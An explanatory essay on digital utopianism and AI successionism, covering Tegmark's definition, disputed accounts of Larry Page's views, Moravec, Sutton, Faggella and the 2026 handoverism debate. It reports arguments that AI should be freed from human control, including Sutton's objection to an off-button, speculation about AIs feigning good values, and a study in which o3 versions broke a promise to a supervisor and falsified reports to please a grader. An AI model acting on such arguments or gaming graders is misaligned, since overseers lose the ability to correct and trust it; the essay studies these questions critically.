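# Digital Utopianism: The View That AI Successors Should Replace Humanity

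## Where the term comes from and what Larry Page is reported to have said

Digital utopianism is the view that digital life, meaning minds that run on computers instead of in brains, is the next stage in the history of life. Its supporters believe that people should welcome digital life and have almost nothing to fear from leaving it free. The physicist Max Tegmark named the view in *Life 3.0* (2017) and called Larry Page its most influential advocate. Page co-founded Google and was still running it when Tegmark heard him defend the idea at a party in 2015.

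Other thinkers go further and hold that AI should replace humanity as the leading form of life even if humans die out, a position usually called successionism. Elon Musk, once Page's close friend, has told a court that Page holds a similar view. Whether Page does is a separate question from what Tegmark's term means.

### Tegmark's definition

Tegmark describes a digital utopian as someone who sees digital life as a "natural and desirable" stage for the evolving cosmos to reach next. Such a person also expects the outcome to be good, with near certainty, if humans leave digital minds free and do not try to stop or enslave them. His one-sentence definition combines different kinds of claims.

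"Natural" is a claim about how the universe develops. Tegmark counts as life any process that can maintain its complexity and replicate, so life doesn't require cells or feeling. He then sorts life into three stages by how much of itself it can design, and in this sequence digital life looks like the next step. Bacteria evolve both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans evolve their bodies but learn most of what they know, which amounts to designing their own software. Life 3.0, which gives the book its title, would design its hardware too. Bacteria-like life appeared about four billion years ago and humans about a hundred thousand years ago, and many AI researchers told Tegmark that the third stage might arrive within a century.

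"Desirable" is a value judgement, and it does not follow from "natural", since many natural developments are bad for everyone they affect. The last part is a prediction about what will happen if people adopt a particular policy. It is the strongest of the claims because it is stated with near certainty. Someone could accept that digital life is natural and desirable and still reject the prediction. Tegmark comes close to this position. He writes with real feeling about life spreading through a mostly dead cosmos, but he thinks a good outcome depends on work people do beforehand.

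The definition does not call for humans to disappear and, if anything, implies that they will do well. Tegmark sorts expert opinion by when, if ever, people expect AI to match humans at every cognitive task, and by whether they think advanced AI will be good for humanity. Digital utopians mostly expected AI to reach that level within twenty to a hundred years, and they thought a good result for humanity was virtually guaranteed. A successionist, by contrast, need not care much whether advanced AI is good for humanity.

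The people Tegmark calls techno-skeptics were equally untroubled, but only because they thought human-level AI was hundreds of years away. Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 percent sure that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and would not lower the figure to 99 percent. Tegmark's own camp, the beneficial-AI movement, includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Its members thought human-level AI was a real possibility this century and that the outcome was uncertain, so early safety research could improve the odds of a good one. Tegmark's chart also includes Luddites, who are sure the outcome will be bad and oppose AI.

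Predictions of when AI will reach human level have changed a good deal since then. At a conference that Tegmark helped organise in Puerto Rico in January 2015, AI researchers' median guess was 2055. In April 2026 Musk testified that he expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he is even roughly right, the techno-skeptics no longer have their reason for not worrying, and the remaining disagreement is between the utopians and the beneficial-AI movement.

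That argument depends on two technical terms. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend; Tegmark uses the older phrase "friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours. His definition of digital utopianism mentions freeing, stopping and enslaving digital minds. Alignment, at least as its supporters conceive it, differs from all three because it tries to settle what a mind will want before anyone has to decide whether to release it.

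### The argument in Napa Valley

Tegmark drew the definition from what he witnessed on 18 July 2015 at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley, California. Over dinner, Tegmark and Page discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, meaning that they would have subjective experience. Page thought the question was a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk debated the future of AI into the early hours as a growing crowd watched.

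According to Tegmark, Page's main argument was that life ought to spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it can only do so in digital form. The second claim is plausible enough, since no animal can live for a million years or cross space without a great deal of equipment. But even if digital life is necessary for settling the galaxy, it doesn't follow that the humans who stay behind should give way to it.

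Page feared that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia, and that the military would take over AI, which would have violated Google's slogan, "Don't be evil". Musk kept asking for details, especially about why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything humans care about. Tegmark records no answer to this question in his account of the evening.

At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist" (other writers spell it "speciesist" or "specist"). The word refers to speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. By Tegmark's account, Page extended it to cover treating life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. Page made the accusation during an argument, and it is not part of Tegmark's definition of digital utopianism. A person could expect a wonderful digital future and still see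 nothing wrong with favoring their own species. Tegmark lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Richard Sutton as fellow digital utopians, but does not attribute the accusation to any of them.

Tegmark was there, gives an exact date, and published his account about two years later. He was hardly neutral, since Musk had pledged that January to fund a research programme run by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Yet his portrait of Page is warm, almost admiring, and he plainly wanted to state an opponent's position at its best. He is therefore unlikely to have exaggerated Page's views, though he may have presented them more neatly than Page did.

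Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) give a rougher version in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*. They interviewed more than eighty people, including two guests at the party, and they also place the quarrel beside a swimming pool in July 2015. In their account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed.

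The remark about competition is darker than anything in Tegmark's account. It implies that something loses, and the reporters do not record whether Page would have minded if that were humanity. The remark about merging softens it, since people who merge with machines carry on in some form. Metz and colleagues do not name their two guests, and Tegmark may well have been one of them, so their account may not be independent of his. They also define "specieist" more broadly than he does, as a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. That would include someone who prefers existing people to machines that do not yet exist, which is much harder to call a prejudice than objecting to a mind because it is made of silicon.

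Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), puts the quarrel two years earlier in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. Thier (2023) repeated that date in Fortune, in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*. In this version, Musk warns that AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light. Page finds this sentimental and asks why consciousness copied into a machine would not be just as valuable.

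The date matters to Isaacson's story because he uses the quarrel to explain why Musk tried at the end of 2013 to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind. A quarrel in July 2015 could not explain that. Either Isaacson misdated the party or the two men had much the same argument twice. The second is plausible, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the dangers of AI almost obsessively on his overnight stays at Page's house. In a December 2026 interview, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said the two had talked about AI dozens or hundreds of times.

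The two accounts also differ on consciousness. In Isaacson's, Page bases the worth of machines on their being conscious, while in Tegmark's he dismisses the question of whether they are. Both accounts could be accurate if Page assumed that advanced machines would be conscious and so found the question dull. But defending a future of conscious machines is very different from defending one of machines that feel nothing, and it is unclear from the reports which Page had in mind.

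### Musk's testimony in 2026

The most extreme statement attributed to Page comes from Musk's testimony in Oakland, California, in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said that he called this insane and that Page then called him a speciesist.

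If Page said it, he was willing to accept human extinction on one condition. That goes well beyond Tegmark's account, but strictly it still falls short of successionism, because someone can call an outcome fine without saying it ought to happen. The closest remark in the other accounts is "why would it matter", which Isaacson reports. Page was asking there about machines overtaking humans in ability, though Musk had just mentioned extinction.

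Musk had a strong interest in the story being believed. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and ran a for-profit rival, xAI. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, and he told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a specieist. Making Page sound callous makes that founding look nobler. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, suggested in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. One could also ask whether anyone but Musk has claimed that Page used the word "fine".

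Musk may be honest despite his stake in the story, and Tegmark, who heard the insult, supports that part of his account. Musk's complaint was milder in earlier tellings, though, which gives more reason for caution. In interviews in 2023, which Thier quotes, he called Page "quite cavalier" about the danger of AI and said that his perception "at least" was that Page did not take safety seriously enough. He also said Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible. Page could have been careless about the risk without being content to see it come true. In the December 2026 interview, Musk recalled telling Page that humans must still exist in the future, and not only machine consciousness, and being called a speciesist for it. He concluded that the man in control of Google's AI *seemed* not to care whether humanity survived. The "fine" remark does not appear in Huxiu's translation, but that is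 an edited selection, so the omission proves little.

Almost none of this comes from Page himself. These reports include no reply from him, and he appears neither to have confirmed nor to have denied Musk's account in public. His opinions are still mostly reported secondhand. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026) traced a remark of his about computing in orbit to a podcast host who was repeating it. A few days earlier, according to Fraga (2026) in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*, Musk had conceded that Page might be right about self-replicating probes exploring the galaxy by 2100, a view that at least fits the argument Tegmark heard by the pool.

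One of Page's public remarks is evidence against the testimony. Thier recounts that in 2014 Page told an interviewer at a TED event that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". Page was praising a friend and may have changed his mind, but this is an odd thing to say for someone who thinks human extinction would be fine.

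It is safe to say that Page argued in July 2015 for a future of digital life, thought Musk's fears overblown, and called Musk a speciesist. Only Tegmark reports the argument about the galaxy and the two worries, and he had little reason to invent them. Only Musk reports that Page was willing to see humanity die out, possibly from a private conversation that nobody else heard, so anyone who repeats the claim should attribute it to Musk. On this evidence, Page counts as a digital utopian in Tegmark's sense, but calling him a successionist depends on trusting Musk's account.

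## Who argues for digital successors, and how far they go

Unlike Page, several thinkers have argued for digital successors in public and under their own names, and some go well beyond what Tegmark heard in Napa Valley. The idea that machines would succeed humans dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that humans were creating their own successors and urged readers to destroy the machines.

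### Moravec: machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a friendly case for digital successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to match humans within a century and then surpass them, and he thought people should feel a parent's pride. Humans would live off the machines' work for a while. Then the machines, like grown children, would leave to seek their fortunes in the wider universe while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

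Moravec's case rests on the idea that humans inherit language, tools and science as well as genes, and that this cultural inheritance is now far larger than the genetic one. So far it has needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can carry it and add to it by themselves, Moravec argued, human genes will no longer be needed. He thought very little would be lost, because the machines would inherit what mattered and have good reason to remember the people who made them. He also imagined a robot surgeon copying a living brain into a computer piece by piece, so that some humans could join their machine successors.

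Moravec's family comparison makes humanity's end sound gentler than it is. Parents die whatever their children do, but humanity could continue indefinitely by having ordinary children, so he needs another cause for its decline and proposes competition. Elsewhere in the book he describes the human race as usurped by its artificial offspring.

### Sutton: why succession is coming and why to welcome it

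Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He argues that succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it, and he made the two arguments separately in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025).

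The argument for inevitability has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

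Sutton concludes that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but they are more open to dispute than he suggested. It is hard to stop a technology without a world government, but countries that agree on little else have phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The last step, that the most intelligent gain power, fits the history of humans and other apes better than it fits human politics, where the cleverest people seldom rule. Sutton could answer that the gap between superintelligence and humans would be more like the gap between species. Even so, the argument does not show that AI will replace humanity, because a world still run by people, with improved brains, would also count as succession.

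It also doesn't show that anyone should want succession. Sutton grants that it could turn out well or badly, and he gives separate reasons for thinking positively about it. He says people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building one would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He then asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". Plants and animals, including humans, make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A designed mind is different because its makers can understand it and change it on purpose, and it can design other minds. Sutton ranks this change from replication to design alongside the formation of stars and the beginning of life.

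He also thinks people can choose to call AIs offspring and celebrate their achievements, or call them strangers and be horrified. He leans towards celebrating, partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He warns humans against feeling entitled to the future because they were here first.

Patel replied that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor. Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. A Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks planned before supporting them. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, and Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Sutton did add that change should be voluntary. That seems hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, since people who object will get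 it anyway.

Sutton was blunter with David A. Price, who wrote about AI's "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay (October 2025). Sutton complained that people assume they should be able to control AI, and asked whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents don't need such a button partly because no child can overpower everyone else. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back.

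### Faggella: a successor has to be worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about which AI should succeed humanity. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would have reason to want it, instead of humanity, to decide the future of life. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he asks for two traits above all. The AI must be conscious, so that its life is worth something to it, and its experience might be much richer than ours. It must also keep developing new abilities and finding new things to value, instead of repeating one task forever.

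Faggella's case starts from evolution. If life had stopped at sea snails, nothing would ever have known music or friendship, and he sees no reason to assume humans are the right place to stop. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that carry it. A brilliant machine that felt nothing would let the flame go out, and so would one that turned the galaxy into a calculator. Faggella thinks the present race between AI companies could easily produce such a machine, and he wants governments to coordinate to slow the race. He therefore does not count as a digital utopian by Tegmark's test, even though he is more willing to see humans give way than Page is in Tegmark's account. He also faces the problem of whether anyone could verify that a machine was a worthy successor.

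In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

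### From digital utopianism to successionism

Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir. They believe AI could become morally superior to us, so they think it is wrong to suppress machines or even to align them with human values, and they would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. Her definition combines four claims that people can accept or reject separately. The table shows where the thinkers discussed so far stand on each.

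| | Digital life should exist and spread | It should be free of human control | It should take over | It is acceptable or good if humans then die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page, on Tegmark's account | Yes | Yes | Not recorded | Not recorded; yes, according to Musk |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, if Tegmark classes him correctly | Only by merging with humans | No; humans carry on in a new form |
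| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if humans are holding the universe back |
| Faggella | Yes | Yes, once it is worthy | Yes, once it is worthy | Yes, if the successor is worthy |

A digital utopian needs to accept only the claims about spreading and freedom, plus Tegmark's prediction that everything will turn out well. A successionist also wants AI to take over and accepts that humans may go extinct as a result. The first position doesn't logically imply the second. Someone could want digital life to fill the galaxy but still answer to humans, and digital life could be free without ruling humans, just as free people live together without one of them ruling the rest.

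Sutton's premise is that the most intelligent things gain power. If he is right, freeing superintelligent minds means letting them take over, whatever their makers intended. Humans would then survive only if those minds wanted them to or did not bother to remove them. A digital utopian who rejects successionism has to explain either why free digital minds would leave humans in charge or why they would look after humans after taking over.

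### The dispute over the word

Kurzweil is hard to place in the table because he expects humans and machines to merge rather than one to replace the other. His 2024 book is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. Bloomberg Law's *The World According to AI's Loudest Doomers* (2025) reports that Kurzweil, whom Page hired to work on machine learning at Google, once predicted that consciousness would move from mortal bodies to the cloud.

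In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that much of Silicon Valley wants our species to be replaced by posthumans, beings with far more than human abilities. But these people want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. They may strongly object to separate AIs displacing humanity "like an invasive species", and Torres thinks the word "successionism" draws attention away from them. In Torres's view, both sides favour human extinction and disagree about which kind.

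Torres cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an example. Altman has said that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company that proposes to digitise his brain after his death. Another example is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he says this carries risks.

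Torres recognizes that neither man has called for ordinary humans to disappear. Torres distinguishes a "replacement view" from a "coexistence view", in which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay, but finds coexistence implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would run everything and would see ordinary humans as useless creatures using up resources that posthumans could put to better use.

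The point about vocabulary is a good one, because someone who wants every human to become software also wants the species to end, and "successionism", as most people use it, does not cover them. The argument that posthumans and humans would not coexist is weaker. These posthumans would be former humans, many of them with parents or friends who had chosen to stay human, and people already spend a lot on relatives and animals that are of no use to them. Torres may still be right about what would happen, but someone who wrongly expects coexistence has made a bad prediction, and it is misleading to call them "pro-extinctionist" for it.

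### Handoverism

In late 2026 a related argument broke out over people who want humanity to survive but to entrust the direction of its future to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this view handoverism. She treats it separately from the view of people who would welcome extinction, to whom she says she has little to say. As an example, she quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. This condition also sets his view apart from successionism, since Samuel's successionists think it wrong to align AI with human values at all.

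Some of the people Teslo describes are more resigned than enthusiastic. A developer at a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option after superintelligence. He thought it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would get to consent to it. This objection applies even if the AI is perfectly kind, unlike the objection that AI could cause extinction.

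Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines the view almost identically, as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI with the final say over humanity's future. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so the figure is probably an impression from conversations.

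Amodei became the centre of the dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe to do so. She also reported that Amodei had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, but that he has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society.

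Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. He denied believing that people should surrender human free will to AI, writing that "it's absurd to suggest that I do" (Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his principle that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He rejected handoverism most directly in a passage included in a Chinese translation of the post, in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), where he said that the case against autocracy applies word for word to rule by AI and that handing government to AI is a bad idea. He distinguished this from letting AI do a particular task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said there might have to be limits on AI building its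 own successors.

Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. He thinks readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements.

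Most of the remarks that Mills lists are about particular jobs, and Amodei's distinction covers them. The hardest to fit is a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. That comes close to governing, but he offered it as only one possibility. Going by his own words, Amodei is not a handoverist. Mowshowitz is gloomy about whether Amodei's company is heading for a handover anyway. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, and that not building superintelligence is the only alternative that isn't worse.

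### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk quarrelled with Page over this subject, but his own position has become hard to classify. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system. *The Silicon Man* (2026), Ginevra Davis's essay in Arena Magazine, opens with that tweet. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

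Many readers thought Musk had changed sides. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces several reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball took Musk to mean that humans were building a successor species, but Ball works for OpenAI, which Musk had sued. Teslo, who has no such stake, also thinks Musk has accepted the possibility of replacement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) took the milder view that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success while keeping his concerns about safety.

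Musk's sentence supports only part of his critics' reading. He plainly welcomes the spread of digital minds, as Page did, but he doesn't say what happens to humans afterwards. His bootloader metaphor leaves this open too, because a bootloader has nothing to do once the main system is running but stays on the disk in case the machine has to start again.

Musk's own explanation, in a December interview two months later, was similar. Huxiu reported him as saying that humans may be the bootloader but that he was still on "team human", and that ideally superintelligent AI would look after humanity. According to 凤凰网's account of the same interview, he refused to reduce humanity to a bootloader because digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable, while humans have already shown that they can survive on Earth. On that evidence he is not a successionist, but his argument treats humans as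 a backup and would no longer hold if the machines proved reliable.

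## Would digital minds left free make a good future?

Musk wants the machines to prove reliable before they are left free. The digital utopians Tegmark describes are almost certain of a good outcome without any such proof. Tegmark records no answer from Page on this point, so the reasons for their confidence have to come from other sources.

### From natural to good

Defenders of digital life often start by arguing that minds that can redesign themselves look like the next stage of evolution. Even if they are, that does not make them good, because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies. It produced human friendship but also smallpox, which spread very successfully until people eradicated it, and hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to do so.

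In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) takes the evolutionary case seriously because he once believed it. He still expects machines to surpass humans in nearly every ability that matters, but argues that this doesn't show they should replace us. He calls the step from "superior" to taking over the cosmos a "non sequitur from hell". He also doubts that replacement will happen, since he thinks people want to survive and nobody would invest in a machine meant to supplant them. This second argument is weaker, because people could gradually hand over control without anyone paying for a replacement. Shapiro considers this possibility but does not find it convincing.

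To reach the conclusion from the trend, a proponent needs a standard for what makes a future good and a reason to think that evolution, or competition between AI companies, will meet it. Sutton and Faggella both supply a standard, but a reason is harder to find. The best may be Faggella's point that evolution led from sea snails to creatures that make music, so the next stage may also bring goods that humans can't imagine. But the goods that humans know arose in particular circumstances. Friendship is useful to an animal that cannot survive alone, and a mind that can copy itself may have no use for it. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that art may come mostly from a drive to impress others, and music from accidents of how the human brain works. Training an AI ruthlessly for one goal might remove both.

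### Clever minds with worthless goals

In the fifth chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark objects that a civilisation is not better just because it is more powerful. He imagines elephants a hundred thousand years ago discussing whether humans might one day kill them all. The elephants can't see why humans would, and never guess that a cleverer species would kill them for something as trivial as carving their tusks into status symbols. By Tegmark's count, humans have since driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct.

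An AI's reasons could be even more trivial. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It turns as much of the Earth as it can into paper clips and then expands into space. It has nothing against humans but kills them because it can use their atoms. Bostrom deliberately chose a silly goal to show that an AI's intelligence and its goals are independent. Tegmark makes the same point with chess programs. Most play to win, but some compete at losing chess, where the aim is to lose, and they are about as smart as the ordinary ones.

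Tegmark adapts another example from Moravec's *Mind Children*, though it counts somewhat against Moravec's own side. Humans receive a radio message from space containing a computer program, and they run it. The program is an AI that improves itself, takes over the world and covers the planets with factories. It builds a shell around the Sun to collect energy for antennas the size of the solar system. The last humans die believing that at least something magnificent is under way, but the antennas only send the same message on to other civilisations. Someone from a long-dead civilisation created the message billions of years ago as a sick joke.

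This example is a stronger objection to digital utopianism than the paper clips are. The message maintains its complexity and replicates, so it counts as life by Tegmark's definition. It also spreads through the galaxy in digital form, which is what Page said life should do. If that future is worthless, spreading digital life is not enough to make a future good.

A common reply is that no real superintelligence would be so stupid, because moral understanding is part of understanding the world, and a mind that reasons better than humans will come to value better things. This argument requires that there are moral facts to discover and that a mind that discovers them will also care about them. The second assumption is the weak point, since a skilled torturer can understand pain very well and still inflict it. An AI could likewise know exactly what people mean by kindness and still aim only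 to make paper clips.

A better reply is that it's wrong to picture unaligned AIs as wanting only to make paper clips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much of the pessimism comes from a stereotype that any AI will end up with alien or random desires unless people take extraordinary care to align it. The essay has a point, since companies train today's models on an enormous amount of human writing, which makes random desires less likely. But human-like desires are not very reassuring, given how humans have treated elephants. Companies also train their models further with rewards, which can change what the models aim at.

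Other optimists argue that, over the long run, groups that trade and keep their promises outgrow groups that cheat and fight, so the minds that inherit the galaxy will be cooperative. This makes a future of endlessly warring machines less likely, but cooperation is most useful between parties that can help or hurt each other. Humans cooperate with one another across continents, including to run slaughterhouses. Superintelligent AIs might likewise keep every promise to one another and still decide that humans offered nothing as valuable as the land they lived on. The argument also assumes many separate AIs with different aims. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, but he isn't sure that many copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind.

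The reply most relevant to freedom is that control causes the conflict its supporters fear. An AI that expects humans to shut it down has more reason to hide its aims and strike first than one that humans leave alone. Tegmark's own list of motives for a conquering AI gives this some support, because it includes fear of the thousands of hydrogen bombs that humans keep ready to launch. Control may also be wrong in itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. It also cites a response by Vacek, who thinks people should want limited but still considerable control over AIs.

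The reply works well for an AI that would be friendly if humans stopped threatening it. It doesn't help with the paper-clip maker, which doesn't act out of resentment. Freeing an AI is also much harder to undo than keeping it under control, so people who don't know which kind they have built should find out before they free it. An aligned AI would have little reason to rebel in any case.

Chin and colleagues offer another solution by defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. That would suit digital utopians who expect humans to do well, but only if free AIs leave people enough room and resources to pursue their goals.

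### Descendants or conquerors?

Tegmark describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. In the "conquerors" scenario, AIs kill everyone, probably by a method that people would not understand until it was too late. In the "descendants" scenario, which he bases on Moravec's idea of machines as children, every person gets an adorable robot child that learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud. Humans slowly die out, either because of a worldwide one-child policy or because life is so entertaining that few people bother to have children, and the last generation thinks itself the luckiest ever.

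Most people would find the second scenario far less horrible. Tegmark argues that, even counting the billions of years that follow, the two scenarios differ only in how the AIs treat the last humans and what those humans believe. That is true only if the AIs are the same in both. If the robot children really hold the values they seem to, they will build a better future than the conquerors would.

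The last humans may have no way to tell whether their robot children will make a good future. The robots could be playing along, waiting until everyone has died happy before pursuing a goal such as making paper clips. People are easily tricked into affection, and a machine far cleverer than its parents would know how to do it. Tegmark compares the parents' position to writing a will when nobody will be around to enforce it.

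### Evidence from present models

Researchers can now test for a simple problem related to feigned values. When companies train models by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often assigns the rewards. Suppose one model's goal is to do what its developers intend and another's is to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two models will behave identically.

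Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell models that seek reward from models that care about their developers' wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and gave them false beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. A model that sought reward should follow the grader in both cases, and one that cared about its developers' wishes should follow the leaders.

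In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the late version recalled that its developers counted any broken commitment as a failure, but it worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer, so it made the promise and broke it.

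A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence again grew over the training run, while the balance between users, leaders and the law changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known authority, and the method identified that authority in most cases.

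The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. Researchers could also detect the problem, which is somewhat encouraging. But Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which may notice that someone has planted the beliefs. Some models already recognise simpler tests that openly state the grader's preference, and in one case a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly when they broke into real systems during tests, but that it had found no goals beyond the assigned task.

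The o3 result shows that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good values, and that training a model to succeed can make that evidence weaker. None of this is enough to predict what a superintelligence would want. Its makers may train it quite differently, and a model that acts to get a high score from a grader need not have hidden long-term plans. But anyone who is almost certain of a good outcome needs a reason to think this problem, which got worse in this run, will go away as AIs become more capable.

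### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Successors could have admirable goals and still feel nothing. Tegmark thinks a universe of unconscious machines is arguably the worst outcome imaginable, because nobody would be there to find any of it beautiful. Conversely, if the paper-clip maker enjoyed making every clip, some utilitarians would have to count its universe as a good one. Whether successors would be conscious therefore seems to matter, although Page told Tegmark the question was a red herring.

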